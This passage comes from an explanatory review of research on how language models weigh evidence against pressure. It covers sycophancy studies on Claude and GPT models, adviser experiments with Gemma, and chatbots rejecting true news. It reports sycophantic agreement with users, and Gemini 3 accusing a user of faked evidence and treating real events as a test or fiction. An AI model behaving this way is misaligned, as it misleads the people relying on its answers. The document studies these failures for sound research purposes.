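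GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. So higher confidence did make models more likely to keep their answers, though less consistently in the Gemini models. The score uses only the order of the groups, so a model whose rate of keeping answers rose steadily from 50% to 59% across the ten groups would get a perfect +1, even though its confidence had made little difference.

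The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts, the score was 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often the model repeated its answer, but −0.89 when they used the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. The negative score means that Llama most readily abandoned the answers it had rated most likely to be true.

On average, all seven models kept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. GPT-4o kept 76.7% of its correct answers and 60.2% of its incorrect ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 60.7% and 27.2%. Gemini was therefore more selective, even though it scored lower for consistency. But part of its advantage comes from a mathematics test on which it made very few mistakes. A bare challenge gives a model no information about the question, so a model that drops a wrong answer after one has probably solved the problem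 again and done better, which is useful but different from weighing evidence.

Pal and colleagues separately tested how models respond to evidence without pressure. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then supplied the remaining measurements and asked again. Every model except GPT-4o was less accurate after receiving the extra measurements. The test may underestimate the models, because they had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, but it shows that a model can respond to evidence and become less accurate.

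In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength of the evidence exactly. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded its confidence. Then they told it that another model had chosen the other latitude, and how often that model was right. In some trials they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

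With two options, it is simple to work out when to switch. If Gemma has confidence *p* in its answer and the adviser is right with probability *q*, Bayes' rule changes the odds on Gemma's answer to

p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)

This falls below 1 exactly when *p* is less than *q*. Gemma should therefore switch only if the adviser's reliability exceeds Gemma's confidence. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behavior when its first answer was hidden.

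| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched at least half the time if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The more confident Gemma was in an answer, the more accurate an adviser had to be to overturn it, as it should be. But Gemma gave opposing advice far too much weight. It usually gave up answers it held with 0.7 confidence when the opposing adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than a coin flip. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

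When Gemma could see its first answer, opposing advice changed that answer 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Gemma wasn't simply copying what it saw, because on an easy task where the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one, it corrected the answer about three times in four. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a related effect in six open-weight models, which gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user.

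Gemma could seem stubborn or compliant on the same question, given the same advice, depending on whether its earlier answer was still in the context. This complicates any test of resistance that uses conversations, because part of the resistance it measures may come from the model reading its own earlier answer. People also favour options they have already chosen, but experimenters can't make a person forget an answer, so the condition in which the answer is hidden has no direct human equivalent.

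### Evidence and pressure on the same question

In ordinary conversation, evidence and pressure tend to come together, because a user who insists that a model is wrong often gives a reason too. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separated the two in 36 scenarios. In a medical scenario, for instance, the claim might be that a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence would be a relevant new fact about the patient, and the pressure would be a request from someone with a stake in the decision. Each model saw both, only one, or neither. A neutral message replaced the pressure when it was left out, and evidence was replaced by a remark that leaned towards the same conclusion but added no relevant fact.

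The researchers asked for a probability, a verdict (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommended action. For verdicts and actions, they compared responses with and without the evidence. The score was the share of pairs in which the response moved towards the conclusion the evidence favoured, minus the share in which it moved away. They scored pressure in the same way. A score of 1 would mean that every response moved towards the favoured conclusion, and 0 would mean that there was no net movement.

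Evidence affected verdicts more than pressure did, with scores of 0.35 and 0.12 in Qwen3 8B and 0.20 and 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B. For recommended actions, Qwen scored −0.04 for evidence and 0.18 for pressure, but in another run of the same scenarios, evidence outweighed pressure there too. The results therefore don't reliably show that Qwen judged by the facts but acted on the request. Guo and Cui emphasise that such profiles can change with the settings for generating text and the wording of the neutral message.

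They also tried telling models to disregard pressure. With this instruction, Gemma 3 12B's stated probabilities moved less in the requested direction under pressure, but they moved more overall because some now moved the opposite way. Counting only shifts in the requested direction would make this look like an improvement, even though a model that lowers its estimate because a manager wants a high one is still responding to pressure.

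Other studies set evidence directly against pressure. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a model reads material about a universal basic income while a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate urges the opposite conclusion, and training rewards the model for following the material. This treats the laureate's certainty as mere pressure, although a real laureate's opinion on economics is some evidence. The model can't check whether the user is a laureate, which is a good reason to discount the claim but not necessarily to ignore it.

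*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) cites work by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which base models gave a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability. The paper describes training that reverses this, so that a model follows a source's stated reliability over its prestige. Models can therefore learn to be more selective, at least when the prompt states how reliable a source is, but real documents seldom include that information.

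### Sycophancy and openness to correction

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with a user. Researchers usually attribute it to training on human ratings, which rewards humouring the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that it often comes instead from a general tendency to update on whatever the context contains.

Researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. Each question came with a claim in favour of a tempting wrong option, and the researchers varied who made the claim. The models followed credible outside sources far more often than users, and followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. They also followed users more often than neutral third parties, which looks like ordinary sycophancy. When the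 user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

Shapira and colleagues also told each model in one condition that the user would see its answer, and in the other that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. This is good evidence against the idea that the models privately kept the right answer and adjusted their reply for the audience. It is weaker evidence against flattery in general, because a habit of agreeing learned in training might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

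The main result concerns what happens when sycophancy falls. In this comparison, half the claims corrected a mistake the model had made.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

Opus hardly distinguished between a user's opinion and a credible source, and it rejected most of the corrections it should have accepted. A test of sycophancy alone would still rank it above Sonnet. Sonnet distinguished more between opinion and source in absolute terms, but it accepted far too much from both. A selective model would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second, and neither model comes close. Opus's caution may have been partly justified, since the "credible source" was only a line in the prompt that a user could have invented.

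Instructions to be less sycophantic produced the same pattern within a single model. Although the instructions mentioned only users, they also made models less likely to accept answers from credible sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same side effect. Its experiments on four smaller models include a useful control, in which a model reads the same evidence once as a reference note and once as something the user thinks.

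Shapira and colleagues looked for a cause inside two small open-weight models. Using only examples of deference to users, they selected 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less likely to accept corrections from credible sources, while their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they used different examples of deference to users. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights but not all of them, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other.

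Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method that might do this. They train a model to respond to a prompt containing a user's opinion as it would respond to the same prompt without the opinion, and this reduces sycophancy. The method resembles Xu and colleagues' structure-aware training, but removes only the cue that the developer considers irrelevant. Whether the model stays selective depends on which cue the developer chooses, because a model trained in the same way to ignore documents could not be corrected.

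These experiments suggest that models distinguish evidence from pressure only partly and rather unreliably. Models usually give more weight to better sources and defend their answers more often when they are confident in them. But worthless advice also sways them, and their firmness depends on things like whether they can see their earlier answer. It's hard to say how much worse this is than human performance, because these studies compare models with one another or with an ideal reasoner, not with people taking the same tests. Pal and colleagues mention research showing that people often update too little on new evidence. Gemma updated too much on opposing advice, but nobody has asked people about the latitude of the same cities with the same advisers.

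### Refusing to believe the news

Models also reject true claims. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning, WIRED asked the free versions of several chatbots about it, according to an extract on Slashdot, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that it then blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

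The training data of the model behind ChatGPT ended in September 2024. But CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked the same question again two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. Its training had presumably not changed in that time, and CJR concludes that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search.

ChatGPT's first answer would have passed most tests of resistance, because the model held firm when a user's question assumed something that contradicted what it had learned and offered no evidence for it. The same answer would have done equally well if the user had made the invasion up. But the model was far too sure about events after its training ended. Suppose it had started with a 2% credence that such a capture had happened, and thought people were 100 times more likely to ask about one if it had.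 The question alone should then have raised its credence to about 67%, which is more than enough reason to search.

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected genuine evidence of the current date. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince an early version of the model, which had training data ending in 2024 and no internet access, that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts that he showed it news articles, images and search results, but Gemini accused him of uploading fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologised once it could search for itself.

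This was more stubborn than anything the appeals to friendship met with in the conversations about Barcelona, but it isn't better evidence of belief. At least three explanations fit:

- Gemini believed that the year was 2024 and judged the articles to be forgeries. People with strong beliefs do explain evidence away, sometimes by finding flaws that aren't there.
- It had learned to distrust whatever users paste into a prompt. A commenter on the forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether this habit is a side effect of training models to resist *prompt injection*, in which hidden text tries to take control of them. A model with this habit would reject true and false documents alike.
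- It took the whole conversation to be a test or a story. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes the model's reasoning while it edited a newsletter about real events. It decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

In the third case, Gemini would have been supposing that it was 2025 without believing it. In the second, its answer would have depended on how it received the claim and hardly at all on the evidence for it. The same is true of a model that accepts every claim a user makes. An observer can't tell from either blanket acceptance or blanket refusal how the model would respond if the evidence were better or worse.

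Gemini revised its answer about the date after searching, which is more informative than its refusal. Perhaps it reasonably trusted results it had found itself over screenshots from a stranger. But it might have accepted anything the search tool returned. When Slocum and colleagues had a search return a detailed false account, an unaltered model often accepted it.
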